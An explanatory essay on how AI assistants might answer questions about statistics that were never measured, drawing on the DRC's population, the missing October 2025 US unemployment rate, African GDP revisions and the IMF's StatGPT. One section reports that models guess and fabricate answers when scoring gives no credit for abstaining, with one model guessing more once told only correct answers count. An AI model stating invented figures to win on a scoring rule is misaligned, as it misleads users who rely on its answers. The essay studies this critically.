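# How language models should answer factual questions where no ground-truth statistics exist

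## Why some statistics do not exist

People often ask AI assistants for statistics, such as how many people live in a country, how many are out of work, or how many children die before the age of five. In most rich countries, a government office has measured and published the answer, but in many poor countries nobody has done so recently, even though figures still circulate. An assistant can respond to such questions by stating that no figure exists, giving the official number with its source, offering an estimate with a range, or wording its answer to indicate its confidence. Much of the debate over these options began among people who work with official statistics and concerned what statistical agencies should publish.

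A **missing statistic** is a quantity that no census, survey or register has measured for the place and time in question. An **unlearned statistic** is a published figure that the model cannot reproduce. A user may see the same vague or wrong answer in both cases. Better training or a web search can supply an unlearned statistic but not a missing one.

### How statisticians make a national figure

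*Data and methods for the production of national population estimates* (Spoorenberg, 2020) describes methods that range from reading the total off a continuously updated population register to projecting an old census forward with the help of sample surveys. Few countries can rely on a register alone. According to *A lot of population numbers are fake* (Oks), Sweden keeps such an accurate running record of births and deaths that it no longer needs a census.

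Elsewhere the starting point is a census, which tries to count everyone in a territory, usually once a decade, and record each person's age, sex and a few other characteristics. Household surveys collect more detail but cover only a sample. Interviewers might ask each woman how many children she has borne, for instance, which yields a fertility rate but no national total. Surveys also depend on the census they are sometimes meant to replace. Salisbury points out in *Why Governments Can't Count* that statisticians need to know the size and make-up of the population to judge whether a sample is representative, and that this requires a full count.

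Civil registration, the official recording of births and deaths as they occur, is used to update population figures between censuses. In much of the world it is too incomplete for this. Salisbury reports that Nigerian authorities registered an estimated 43 percent of births in 2021, and that Lagos state registered only 2 percent of deaths.

Population figures for the years between censuses are projections. The U.S. Census Bureau's *International Database*, which covers more than 200 countries and areas, uses the standard technique, cohort-component projection. Demographers start with a base-year population broken down by age and sex. They apply death rates to each age group and move the survivors up a year, apply birth rates to women of childbearing age to estimate the number of newborns, and add or subtract migrants. The result is the starting point for the next year. Where registration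 of births and deaths is incomplete, the birth and death rates themselves come from surveys.

A new census shows how far off earlier population projections were. Paraguay's 2022 census counted 6.1 million people, which Salisbury puts at 1.4 million fewer than projected from the 2012 census. After ten years, the projection was about 23 percent too high.

Over 40 years of constant growth, an error in the original count stays the same in percentage terms, while an error in the growth rate compounds. If we ignore age structure, a population of size *P* that grows at a constant annual rate *r* will number *P* × (1 + *r*)^*t* after *t* years. A statistician who starts from 30 million people and assumes 3 percent growth will therefore project 97.9 million after 40 years. The table gives the true population, in millions, if one or both of those inputs were wrong.

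| True annual growth | True starting population 28.5 million | 30 million | 31.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 76.5 | 80.6 | 84.6 |
| 3.0% | 93.0 | 97.9 | 102.8 |
| 3.5% | 112.8 | 118.8 | 124.7 |

A 5 percent error in the census stays at 5 percent as the population grows, although the number of people it represents rises from 1.5 million to 4.9 million. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds every year. Half a percentage point is barely noticeable in any single year but puts the total off by about a fifth after 40 years. A 5 percent miscount is not a pessimistic assumption, since Oks cites an undercount of as much as 31 percent in South Africa's most recent census.

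### The population of the Democratic Republic of the Congo

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), then called Zaire, held its first general census in 1984. *Democratic Republic of the Congo, Census, 1984*, a digitised collection from the genealogical organisation FamilySearch, lists 27,560,035 people, which indicates the scale of the count but is not its official total. The World Bank study *Mortality and fertility trends in Zaire* was a first attempt to link the census with a demographic survey of 1955–57, partly to give population projections a baseline. Estimates of the country's population growth therefore rested on two data points nearly three decades apart.

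There has been no second census. The government ordered one in August 2009, and staff then started the preparatory mapping four times without finishing it, according to a university study cited in Oeil d'Afrique's *Recensement RDC* (2026). Mapping began again in Kinshasa on 28 September 2026, according to a Radio Okapi report in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). Workers locate buildings and households and draw the boundaries of counting areas before the operation moves on to other provinces. They were still mapping the capital on 16 October, allAfrica reported, and the government plans the count itself for July 2027. Even that count may be incomplete, because parts of North and South Kivu lie outside the state's control. It would also measure the population in 2027, so the 2020 figure would remain an estimate. That estimate would be considerably better, though, because statisticians could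 interpolate between two censuses instead of extrapolating from one.

Oks reports estimates of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's (DRC) 2020 population ranging from 73 million to 104 million. An **official figure** is a number that a government or international body publishes, whether measured or modelled. The Congolese government's official figure was 94.9 million. Oks quotes the U.S. Census Bureau as saying, "It is unclear how the DRC national statistical office derived its estimate."

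The Bureau's estimate is near the top of that range. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Release Notes* (2019) give a figure of 98.6 million for 2019, and another year of 3 percent growth would bring it to between 101 and 102 million. The same release raised the 2019 estimate by 11.3 million people, or 13 percent, mainly because the Bureau's demographers now believed that fertility was markedly higher than they had previously thought.

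United Nations figures fall in the middle. Statista's *Population of Democratic Republic of Congo from 1800 to 2020 (in millions)* (2019), which draws on UN data, lists 89.56 million for 2020. A later UN-based series, on the reference site Population Checker's *Congo, Dem. Rep* page, lists 95,989,998 for the same year. None of these is close to 73 million, and Oks does not say who produced that estimate, so it deserves less weight than the rest until someone can trace it.

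The range is about as wide as the arithmetic above implies. Starting from a rounded 30 million in 1984, growth of 2.5 percent a year gives 73 million in 2020, and growth of 3.5 percent gives 103.5 million. No agency reached its figure this way, but a disagreement of one percentage point about annual growth is enough to produce the whole range.

Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them rely on the same original data. Flowminder's *Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) Microcensus 2021 Methodology report* (2025) describes one example. WorldPop, a population-mapping group at the University of Southampton, published population estimates for every province in 2020. Their totals came from UN projections based on data from 1984. The satellite imagery behind the maps was recent, but it was used only to distribute the total across the country.

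Flowminder, a population-data foundation, worked with WorldPop, the Kinshasa School of Public Health and the Congolese census bureau to get new population figures for seven of the country's 26 provinces. In March and April 2021, their teams tried to count everyone in 1,596 small areas and reached 1,497 of them. Security risks kept them out of 55 of the others, and flooding, forest, rivers and local refusals kept them out of most of the rest. The planners had already excluded two territories, one because it was too dangerous and the other because it was too hard to get to. The teams found no inhabitants in 94 of the areas they reached. Some of these were abandoned villages, and in others, software had mistaken rocks, termite hills or graves in satellite images for buildings.

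Researchers use counts of this kind to produce a **modelled estimate**, a number they calculate from data on other places or years, or from related data, instead of counting directly. WorldPop has also modelled all 26 provinces using the household registrations that health workers collect during anti-malaria campaigns.

### Four situations that call for different answers

The Congolese case is one of several in which an assistant may have no sound number to give.

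Sometimes nobody has ever measured the quantity. Eritrea has not held a census since it became a state, so only estimates of its population exist, and Oks notes that they differ by a factor of two.

In other places, somebody collected the data, but a government withheld it or rival authorities disputed it. Nigeria held a census in 1973, for example, and the government never published the results. It would be false to answer that "nobody has counted" in such cases, and the user also needs to know about the dispute.

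A language model may well not have learned Botswana's population, even though it has been measured. The March 2022 census counted 2,358,613 people, according to a UN table in COVID-19 Africa Watch's *Population, latest available census and estimates* (2023). The figure is public and recent, but Botswana is a small country, so the number may appear only a few times in a model's training data. An older figure may appear more often. The same table lists a mid-year estimate of 2,444,254 for 2020 or 2021, about 86,000 above the later census count. A model that gives the older estimate has failed to retrieve a measurement, and a lookup would fix the error.

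Some quantities depend on a definition nobody has settled. Published counts of the languages spoken in the DRC include 215 and 242. More fieldwork would not by itself close the gap, because linguists do not agree on where a dialect ends and a separate language begins. Population totals have a milder version of this problem. Some censuses count the people present on the day and others count usual residents, and the UN table shows which method each country used. Both definitions are clear, so an answer only needs to state which one applies.

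A small change in the question can determine whether a statistic is missing or unlearned. The population of the DRC in 2020 is a missing statistic, but the total from the 1984 census was measured. If a model cannot produce that total, the statistic is unlearned.

### A shrinking supply of counts

Development is not steadily filling in missing statistics. Salisbury estimated in 2025 that more than half of all Africans live in a country that has held no census since 2009. Intelpoint's 2026 tally, *Twelve African countries have gone at least a decade without completing a new population census*, lists the DRC first with a gap of 42 years and Somalia second with 40. Oks dates Somalia's last census to 1975, which would make its gap longer than the DRC's, so even the date of the last count can be in doubt. But Intelpoint also reports that Guinea-Bissau has completed a new census and that Cameroon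 and Chad are conducting theirs.

Censuses are delayed partly for long-standing reasons. The US Central Intelligence Agency's *DELAYED POPULATION COUNTS IN KEY COUNTRIES HINDERING NATIONAL DEVELOPMENT PLANS* examines twelve countries without a recent census and attributes the delays to instability and a lack of resources and political will. A census is also the most expensive thing most statistical offices do. In many countries it takes around 10 to 15 percent of the office's budget over a decade, according to a UN-published study quoted by the data vendor East View (2025).

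Censuses in the 2020 round, the UN's label for those due between 2015 and 2024, faced new difficulties, which Jessica Espey of the University of Southampton and colleagues there and at Columbia University described in *Science*. According to SciTechDaily's summary of the paper, the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted fieldwork while public trust in institutions was falling and international support was breaking down, and recent aid cuts by the United States, the United Kingdom and other European countries will probably make matters worse.

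Technology, however, can make censuses cheaper and easier to plan. A Social Science Space article by members of the Southampton group reports that nearly 80 percent of countries collected data on tablets or smartphones in the 2020 round, and that Turkey had cut the cost of its census from $48.3 million to $13.9 million by giving up paper forms in 2011. The *Science* paper also describes building outlines that AI extracts from satellite images as a promising way to help census offices plan fieldwork, citing recent success in the DRC (Columbia's State of the Planet, 2025). But these tools don't solve the problems of bad roads and armed conflict. In the DRC, according to Salisbury, less than 2 percent of the road network is paved, and conflict has displaced 5.6 million people.

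Surveys have been disrupted more abruptly. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) programme, which began in 1985, collects comparable data on births, deaths and health in low- and middle-income countries. Salisbury reports that between 25 and 40 percent of the inputs to the UN's fertility estimates have come from a single DHS question, which asks women how many children they have had. In 2024 the US Agency for International Development signed a $250 million contract to support surveys in more than 50 countries from 2025 to 2030, but the US government ended it in February 2025. The programme was on pause when Salisbury wrote later that year.

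Fertility is the input that moved the Census Bureau's Congolese estimate by 11.3 million. Without new surveys, demographers must carry forward old birth rates as well as old counts, and the errors in the table above can grow for longer. Other sources can only partly replace these surveys. UNICEF's comparable programme, the Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys, collects some of the same data. Malaria-campaign registrations help to estimate how many people live in a district, but their purpose is to distribute supplies, not to measure fertility.

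### How a language model comes to produce a number

During training, a language model adjusts its weights to predict each fragment of text from the text before it. If thousands of pages give roughly the same number after "the population of Japan is", those digits become the likely continuation. When a user asks the question, the model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments, picks one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. This procedure can produce a number even if nobody has counted the thing being asked about. When the training text is thin or contradictory, the model can still produce a number of plausible size. The result may be a **fabricated figure**, a number that the model states as fact with no source or calculation behind it.

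Many assistants can search the web before they answer, which helps when a statistic exists but the model hasn't learned it. When no statistic exists, the search can still return pages with exact figures. Worldometer's *DR Congo Population (LIVE)* gave the country's population as 116,515,415 on 26 July 2026, with a footnote crediting UN data. FRED's *Population, Total for the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes, has an equally exact value for every year from 1960 to 2024, although the country held only one census in that period.

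Prostobank's *Population Democratic Republic of the Congo* gives a population of 112,832,000, which is Worldometer's UN-based figure for mid-2025 rounded to the nearest thousand. It describes its data as official information from the country's last census, but the digitised records of that census include about a quarter as many people. The figure lost its **provenance**, the record of who produced it, from what data, by what method and when, between the UN and Prostobank. A model that learns from such a page, or retrieves it, may repeat the false census attribution along with the number.

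**Abstention** means declining to give the answer asked for, with or without a reason. A **range** is an interval that its producer claims will contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. The span of 73 to 104 million for the DRC runs from the lowest published estimate to the highest. It is not a range in this sense because nobody has attached a probability to it, and the true value could lie outside it. The DRC is a **data-poor country**, one whose censuses, surveys or registers are old, incomplete or absent.

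Researchers judge a model's stated confidence in two ways. **Calibration** is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 of them should be correct. **Discrimination** is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can have one without the other. For example, a model that is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to trust. Both measures require known correct answers, so neither can be applied to questions about a missing statistic.

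## The case for answering that no figure exists

If nobody has measured a quantity, an assistant can say so and give no number. Supporters of this answer can argue that people use published numbers in ways the underlying data cannot support, and that leaving the gap open shows governments and donors where to collect data.

Both arguments come from economists, Morten Jerven and Charles Manski, who were writing about statistical agencies and the people who use their figures, not AI systems. Neither recommends silence as a general policy. Jerven wants openness about weak data and steadier funding for statistical offices, and Manski wants agencies to publish ranges.

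### How weak numbers get used

Jerven's *Poor Numbers* (2013) examines how African statistical offices calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. An office makes a detailed estimate for one base year and then updates it annually, often using substitutes for missing data. For example, it may use cement production or imports to estimate growth in construction. If it has no data on food production, it may multiply an assumed number of calories per person by a guess at the farming population. A GDP figure can therefore depend on a population guess that few readers would look for.

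Zambia's statistical office openly marked the guesses in its 1978 accounts, with one asterisk for a "guestimate" and two for a "guestimate with a weak basis". But such marks only help people who see them, and Jerven thinks the most pressing problem is that users don't know how poor the data are. Scholars who do know often depend on the same datasets for their own work, and tend to mention their doubts only in footnotes.

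In November 2010, Ghana's statistical service moved its base year from 1993 to 2006, and GDP rose by 62.8 percent, according to a table in Jerven's *Why We Need to Invest in African Development Statistics* (2013). Only the measurement had changed. Jerven recounts in World Politics Review's *Going Missing* that the country moved from the low-income to the lower-middle-income group overnight. *Africa's Poor Numbers* (Inquisitive Bird, 2025) quotes the conclusion of Shanta Devarajan, then the World Bank's chief economist for Africa, that "we did not know how well Ghana was doing".

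The same table has an even larger revision for the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where a new base year raised GDP by 66.4 percent. Inquisitive Bird also reports that an informant at the World Bank's Kinshasa office told two researchers that experts and consultants settled the size of the Congolese economy over a pint of beer. This is one person's anecdote, but the size of the revision makes it easier to believe. Income per head is even less certain because it also depends on the population. Published population estimates for 2020 range from 73 to 104 million, so the same GDP gives an income per head 42 percent higher with the lowest estimate than with the highest.

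Most revisions were much smaller, however. GDP changed by less than 15 percent in 14 of the 18 countries in the table, and by 1.2 percent in Mauritius. The statistician Ben Kiregyera used these data to argue that Ghana was atypical. Jerven replied that the table left out countries that had yet to revise their figures, above all Nigeria, which was still using a base year of 1990. Nigeria's 2014 revision raised its GDP by 89 percent, so Jerven's caution was justified. Before a revision, users cannot easily tell how much a country's GDP will change.

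This is a good reason to distrust an unexplained figure. It does not show that people would have done better with no figure, since Ghana's government had to set budgets before 2010.

### Whether a visible gap leads to better data

Manski calls exact predictions and estimates that rest on weak assumptions "incredible certitude" (*The lure of incredible certitude*, 2020). One of his objections is that policymakers who believe the existing numbers are accurate will not see the value of research to improve them. A minister who trusts Worldometer's exact population total for the DRC has less reason to pay for a census than one who knows that the last census was in 1984.

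Manski lists six practices that contribute to incredible certitude, a typology that *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) restates. At least two of them fit the Congolese figures:

- **Conventional certitude** is a figure that people generally accept as true although it may not be. The Congolese government's total for 2020 becomes one whenever somebody repeats it as a count.
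- **Dueling certitudes** are contradictory figures that rest on different assumptions. The US Census Bureau and the United Nations have each published exact totals for the DRC that disagree by millions.

A third practice, **wishful extrapolation**, is projecting from assumptions that do not hold. It may also apply, but only a new census could show that.

Jerven would start with an open survey of what is and isn't known in each country, but even that is difficult. In 2013 the African Development Bank and the International Monetary Fund both reported the base years of African GDP series, and they disagreed about Ethiopia, Guinea, Togo and others. The Bank also wrote that Nigeria had not held a population census for 20 years, although Nigeria held one in 2006. An assistant that tells users "no figure exists" relies on this kind of information, which even a major institution can get wrong.

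Exposing a gap may also not bring in money to fill it. Manski cites an observation from 1963 that US agencies defended their statistics too strongly because Congress might cut their funding if it doubted the figures. A World Bank programme that Jerven quotes describes a similar trap, in which poor statistics reduce demand for statistics, and low demand further reduces funding for statistics offices. In the DRC, exposure has not yet led to a census, although the African Development Bank drew attention to the missing one in 2013.

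Manski recommends giving a range. He suggests, for instance, that the US Congressional Budget Office publish a low and a high estimate of what a bill would cost. He considers three defences of exact figures: that people cannot cope with uncertainty, that a single figure makes decisions simpler, and that a shared figure helps people coordinate. He finds these defences have limited appeal at most. Anyone who wants an assistant to give no number therefore needs a further argument, such as that the only credible range is too wide to be useful, or that people will drop the range and keep its midpoint.

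### The US unemployment rate for October 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the US unemployment rate, has no rate for October 2025. The rate comes from the Current Population Survey, for which the Census Bureau interviews a sample of households every month. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November suspended all work on the survey. Interviewers did not collect the October data afterwards either, according to the BLS report *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. No later revision can supply the missing rate, because the interviews never took place.

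Bloomberg Law's *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown* (2025) reported that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had cancelled its October jobs report. The report normally combines two surveys, and the BLS still obtained October payroll figures from employers, which it planned to release with November's. The BLS therefore measured the number of jobs on US payrolls in October 2025, but not the unemployment rate. An assistant that knows only about the cancelled report could answer a question about either figure incorrectly.

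The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* also lists state and metropolitan unemployment rates and the headline consumer price index among the October figures the bureau would not publish.

The BLS marks the missing household data differently in each format:

| Format | What appears for October 2025 | Explanation supplied with it |
|---|---|---|
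| Published tables | A dash | None described |
| Online database, web display | A dash with a footnote number | "Data unavailable due to the 2025 lapse in appropriations" |
| Excel spreadsheet | A blank cell | The same footnote |
| CSV and text files | A dash | None |
| API, for automated requests | A dash | The same footnote |

Analysts often load CSV files into software, and those files don't explain why a value is missing. If a program discards the row with a dash for October, November follows directly after September, and a two-month change looks like a one-month change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics accounted for the gap in its own tests. The unemployment rate had to move by 0.21 percentage points in September to count as a statistically significant change, and by 0.26 points in November, partly because the November comparison covered two months.

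The BLS still published an annual average for 2025, using the other 11 months, and warned that it was not strictly comparable with other years. It published no fourth-quarter average because a third of that quarter's data was missing. One missing month can distort a quarterly average more than an annual one. If the true October rate was 0.3 points above the average of the other months in each period, leaving it out would make the annual average too low by 0.025 points (0.3 ÷ 12), which would often disappear in rounding, and the quarterly average too low by 0.1 points (0.3 ÷ 3).

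The Bureau of Labor Statistics left October blank because it publishes this rate as a survey result and had no survey for that month. It could have estimated October from September and November, and the result would probably have been close. The DRC's population is much harder to estimate, yet several organisations publish it to the last person. So the likely accuracy of an estimate does not explain why some organisations publish a figure and others don't.

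The Bureau of Labor Statistics said it could not provide specific guidance on how to deal with the missing October observations for consumer prices. Leaving the gap open means that analysts who need a continuous series must fill it themselves, and they may fill it in different ways.

Asking for the October rate is a useful test of an assistant because the agency has documented that no figure exists. A wrong reply might give September's or November's rate as October's, average the two without saying so, or repeat a forecast from before the cancellation. A good reply would say that the BLS never collected the data and offer the September and November rates, each labelled with its month.

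### Why scoring can reward a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) argues that models keep inventing facts partly because most tests give a wrong answer the same score as no answer. It proposes telling the model a confidence threshold, *t*, then awarding 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error.

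Suppose a model's answer has probability *p* of being right. Its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The denominator is positive for any threshold below 1, so the expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Since abstaining scores zero, answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. For a model that is 60 percent confident, the rule works out like this:

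| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. The formula gives 3.)

Under plain accuracy scoring (the first row), a wrong answer loses no points, so any answer with some chance of being right has a better expected score than not answering. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average by naming a random day. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

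The effect is large enough to change which model looks better. The team's later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and didn't answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, GPT-5-mini does better, averaging −0.05 points per question to o4-mini's −0.56. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini guessed far more often and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

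The 2026 version calls a question with its scoring rule attached an "open rubric". In February 2026 the researchers tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Grok 4 fell from 49 to 36 percent. When the question stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

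### "No figure exists" is different from "I don't know"

SimpleQA questions have known answers, so a model that can't answer one correctly has failed to recall something. Abstaining on such a question earns zero, which is better than the score for a wrong answer and worse than the score for a correct one. When a statistic doesn't exist, saying so is the correct answer and should earn the full point.

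"No figure exists" is a claim about what statisticians have done, whereas "I don't know" describes the assistant's own knowledge. The claim is correct for the US unemployment rate in October 2025 but wrong for Botswana's population, which a census measured in 2022. Wrongly saying that no figure exists should be penalized as heavily as giving a wrong number.

The same threshold therefore applies to the claim that no figure exists. Suppose *t* is 0.75 and an assistant is 70 percent sure that nobody measured the October rate. It should say "I don't know", or search. If it then finds the BLS notice and becomes 99 percent sure, saying that no figure exists has an expected score of (0.99 − 0.75)/0.25, or 0.96. An assistant that said "no figure exists" by default to any hard question would still be guessing.

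Test designers can count "no figure exists" as a correct answer. The 2026 paper mentions the Bias Benchmark for QA, in which "I don't know" is the listed answer to many questions. One question describes two people of different religions running from an explosion and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some real-world questions are unanswerable. But questions about missing statistics need not lower accuracy if the answer key accepts a correct statement that nobody has measured them.

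The answer also has to be precise about what is missing. "No official figure exists" is accurate for the October unemployment rate, because the BLS didn't publish one. For the DRC's population, the accurate claim is that no recent count exists. Many population figures have been published, so a user told that there are none could disprove the claim with one search.

Kalai and colleagues' rule also gives less support to abstaining than it first seems to. An assistant should have almost no confidence in any exact figure for the DRC's population in 2020. But it could be over 90 percent confident that the true number was between 60 and 120 million, and under the rule, giving that range is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues say that a model should give the most useful response in which its confidence reaches the threshold, and for many missing statistics that could be a broad estimate.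 They acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores the size of an error, which matters a great deal when the answer is a population.

### When people read a blank as zero

A serious objection to leaving gaps is that people may treat a missing number as zero, or as a sign that there is no problem. In common spreadsheet programs, a formula that subtracts one cell from another automatically treats an empty cell as zero. The BLS leaves October blank in its Excel files, so a formula that doesn't check for blanks could show unemployment falling to zero that month.

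Official totals can contain the same mistake. Jerven quotes a review of Ghana's revised GDP which found that the figure still left out informal producers, such as unregistered traders and workshops, because there were no data on them. Leaving a sector out of a sum has the same effect as recording its output as zero, which is one reason African statisticians guess at unrecorded activity instead of omitting it. A health ministry that distributes vaccines by district population faces a similar problem, because a district with no figure could receive no vaccines.

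Supporters of the no-figure answer can reply that an assistant, unlike a blank cell, can say that the quantity is unknown rather than zero, why nobody measured it, and when a measurement might come. This reply is good when a person reads the answer, but weaker when a program extracts a value and discards the text around it, as the CSV files show. A no-figure answer also leaves the vaccine planner without a number to use, and the assistant's caution achieves little if the planner then takes one from a website that does not say where its figures came from.

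Jerven also warns that a lack of firm facts leaves room for people to negotiate the numbers. If an assistant gives no estimate, officials and donors may still agree on one that suits them. That seems most likely where money depends on the figure.

### The answer for the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Someone who holds this view could still give the 1984 census total, since it was a real measurement. But Manski warns against replacing the quantity people care about with one that is easier to state exactly, because readers may confuse the two. A strict version of the answer leaves the old total out unless the user asks for it. To the question "How many people live in the Democratic Republic of the Congo?", it would reply:

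> Nobody has counted the population since 1984, when the country held its only census. The government plans the next one for July 2027. The population is certainly in the tens of millions at least, but the exact totals online are projections from old and incomplete data, and they disagree by millions. I would not use any of them as a measured figure. If you need a number for planning and tell me what it is for, I can help you find out what data exist for the area concerned.

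## The case for quoting the official figure and its source

People who need a number will usually find one, whatever an assistant tells them. An assistant could therefore give the figure that the responsible public body has published, name that body, and leave out its own estimate.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has designed a system on this principle. In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) recommend that language models interpret the question and take the number from statistical agencies' databases. Their recommendation concerns statistics that agencies have already published. Where nobody has measured the quantity, the published number is itself a modelled estimate, and the case for quoting it also depends on older arguments about the purpose of statistical agencies.

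### Why defer to a public body

A statistical office publishes under its own name, and outsiders can ask how it reached a figure and press it to correct mistakes. When the U.S. Census Bureau raised its 2019 estimate of the DRC's population by 11.3 million, it published the change and the reason. An assistant's own estimate may appear in a single conversation and leave no public record. Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable, writing for Data Stewards, argue that AI systems should show who produced a figure and, where possible, fetch it from the original source instead of a website that has copied it. Following this advice would have prevented Prostobank from crediting a UN projection to a census.

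Ministries, donors and researchers can also compare their work more easily if they all use the same number, even a wrong one. Suppose the official population is always *k* times the true population *P*. Growth between two years then comes out right, because *k* cancels:

(*kP*₂ − *kP*₁) / *kP*₁ = (*P*₂ − *P*₁) / *P*₁

The error does not cancel when someone orders vaccines or compares income per head with a country where *k* is different. It also reappears when an agency corrects its figures, because the resulting jump looks like growth.

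Manski found little appeal in the argument that exact figures help people coordinate, but the argument is stronger for assistants. An agency publishes one estimate for everybody, while an assistant answers each user separately and could give two officials in the same ministry different population figures for the same district.

Authority also matters, because population totals can decide how many seats a region gets in parliament and how much money it receives. People who think a statistical office has undercounted them can complain to the office, to politicians or to a court, but they have no such recourse if an assistant has quietly adjusted the number.

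This argument assumes that the statistical office can explain its figure. The Census Bureau could not determine how the Congolese office had derived its estimate, so the official source in the DRC is less accountable than its status suggests.

### How StatGPT gets its numbers

Tebrake (2025), in *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, presented the idea to an IMF advisory group as using AI to write a query that software can run against a structured dataset. For a question such as "How fast did Canada's economy grow in 2024?", it works roughly like this:

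1. The model works out which published series the user means. "Growth" usually refers to real GDP, but "inflation" could mean a consumer price index, a chained version of that index, or a price index for the whole economy.
2. It writes a query that specifies the dataset, indicator, country and year.
3. Software sends the query to the agency's API, the interface through which programs request data.
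4. The database returns the stored value, and the assistant shows it to the user.

The model never has to produce the digits itself. Tebrake's slides also list separate software agents for writing queries, answering general questions, supplying background knowledge and finding available datasets. A search of the available datasets could in principle show that the requested statistic does not exist.

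*Knowing When to Ask* (2024), an earlier paper by Google researchers on a similar problem, describes how they trained versions of Google's open Gemma models to consult outside statistical data. Such a model has to learn both when and how to request data. The researchers let it write requests in ordinary language so that it would not need to learn every agency's query format.

The IMF paper recommends more changes for the agencies than for the AI companies. It recommends that the agencies open their data through APIs, improve their metadata (the descriptions of what each number measures, in what unit and for which population) and strengthen their rules for managing data. The World Bank's *AI for Data* programme has similar aims for development statistics.

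### The test with G7 growth rates

To show why such a system was needed, the IMF team asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth rates in the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, from 2018 to 2025. The prompt named the source, the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the procedure and the results:

| How the team entered the prompt | Times entered | Correct |
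|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Once in each of ten conversations | 10 | 17% |
| Repeatedly in one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

The team must have scored parts of tables to get these percentages, because scoring ten whole tables could only give multiples of 10 percent. Each table had 56 values, covering seven countries over eight years. The team may have scored each country's row, since 24 of 70 rows is 34 percent, 12 of 70 is 17 percent, and 5 of 35 is 14 percent. Scoring each value separately could also give these percentages. If the team did that, fewer than one in five values was right when ChatGPT started afresh.

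The test was small, and the ten prompts within one conversation were not independent, since ChatGPT could see its earlier tables and repeat them. The slight fall from 17 to 14 percent rests on five prompts and does not show that loading the publication made ChatGPT worse. But loading it clearly didn't solve the problem, which is surprising because ChatGPT then had the right source.

In this test, an answer was correct if it matched the IMF's publication. Any issue available when the paper came out in March 2026 would have given 2025 growth as a projection or an early estimate. An assistant could therefore have been marked correct for that year by copying a forecast that later proved wrong.

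The errors worried the IMF team because they looked reasonable. In one of Tebrake's examples, an AI tool gave a debt figure of 117.1, while the October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* listed 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. A reader who knew roughly how large the debt was would have had no reason to doubt 117.1. Tebrake's biggest fear was that people would take such figures straight from a chatbot and ignore the disclaimer.

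The paper suggests that people using an ordinary chatbot start with broad prompts, then settle on one dataset, and only then ask for the numbers. For the longer term, it proposes an index of official statistics from around the world that AI systems can search.

### Errors that survive a database query

Tebrake promises "no hallucinations" in slides, and the IMF says its system retrieves the exact published figures every time. A database can return only values it holds, but the model still selects which value to retrieve. If it selects the wrong one, the result is still an exact official figure.

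*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured this risk with 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to fetch and process the data, and attempted each question three times under each of four conditions. An answer counted as correct only if the program ran, used the right dataset and filters, and produced the right values, unit and layout.

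| What the model received | Exactly correct | Wrong, among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Question and dataset name | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| The same, plus a metadata card | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Metadata card, up to three attempts, with error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Metadata card, up to three attempts, without error messages | 76.7% | 20.7% |

With a metadata card that listed the dataset's codes and units, the number of answers that failed because of a wrong filter fell from 39 out of 90 to 4. Extra attempts helped mainly when a program had failed to run, and the error messages made no measurable difference. Even in the best conditions, about one in five programs that ran gave a wrong answer without any warning.

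Most of these questions needed a calculation or a ranking. The model did better on simple retrieval, which is StatGPT's main task. It got 19 of 21 answers right when given the metadata card, three attempts and error messages. Necula also told the model which dataset to use, which a member of the public would rarely do.

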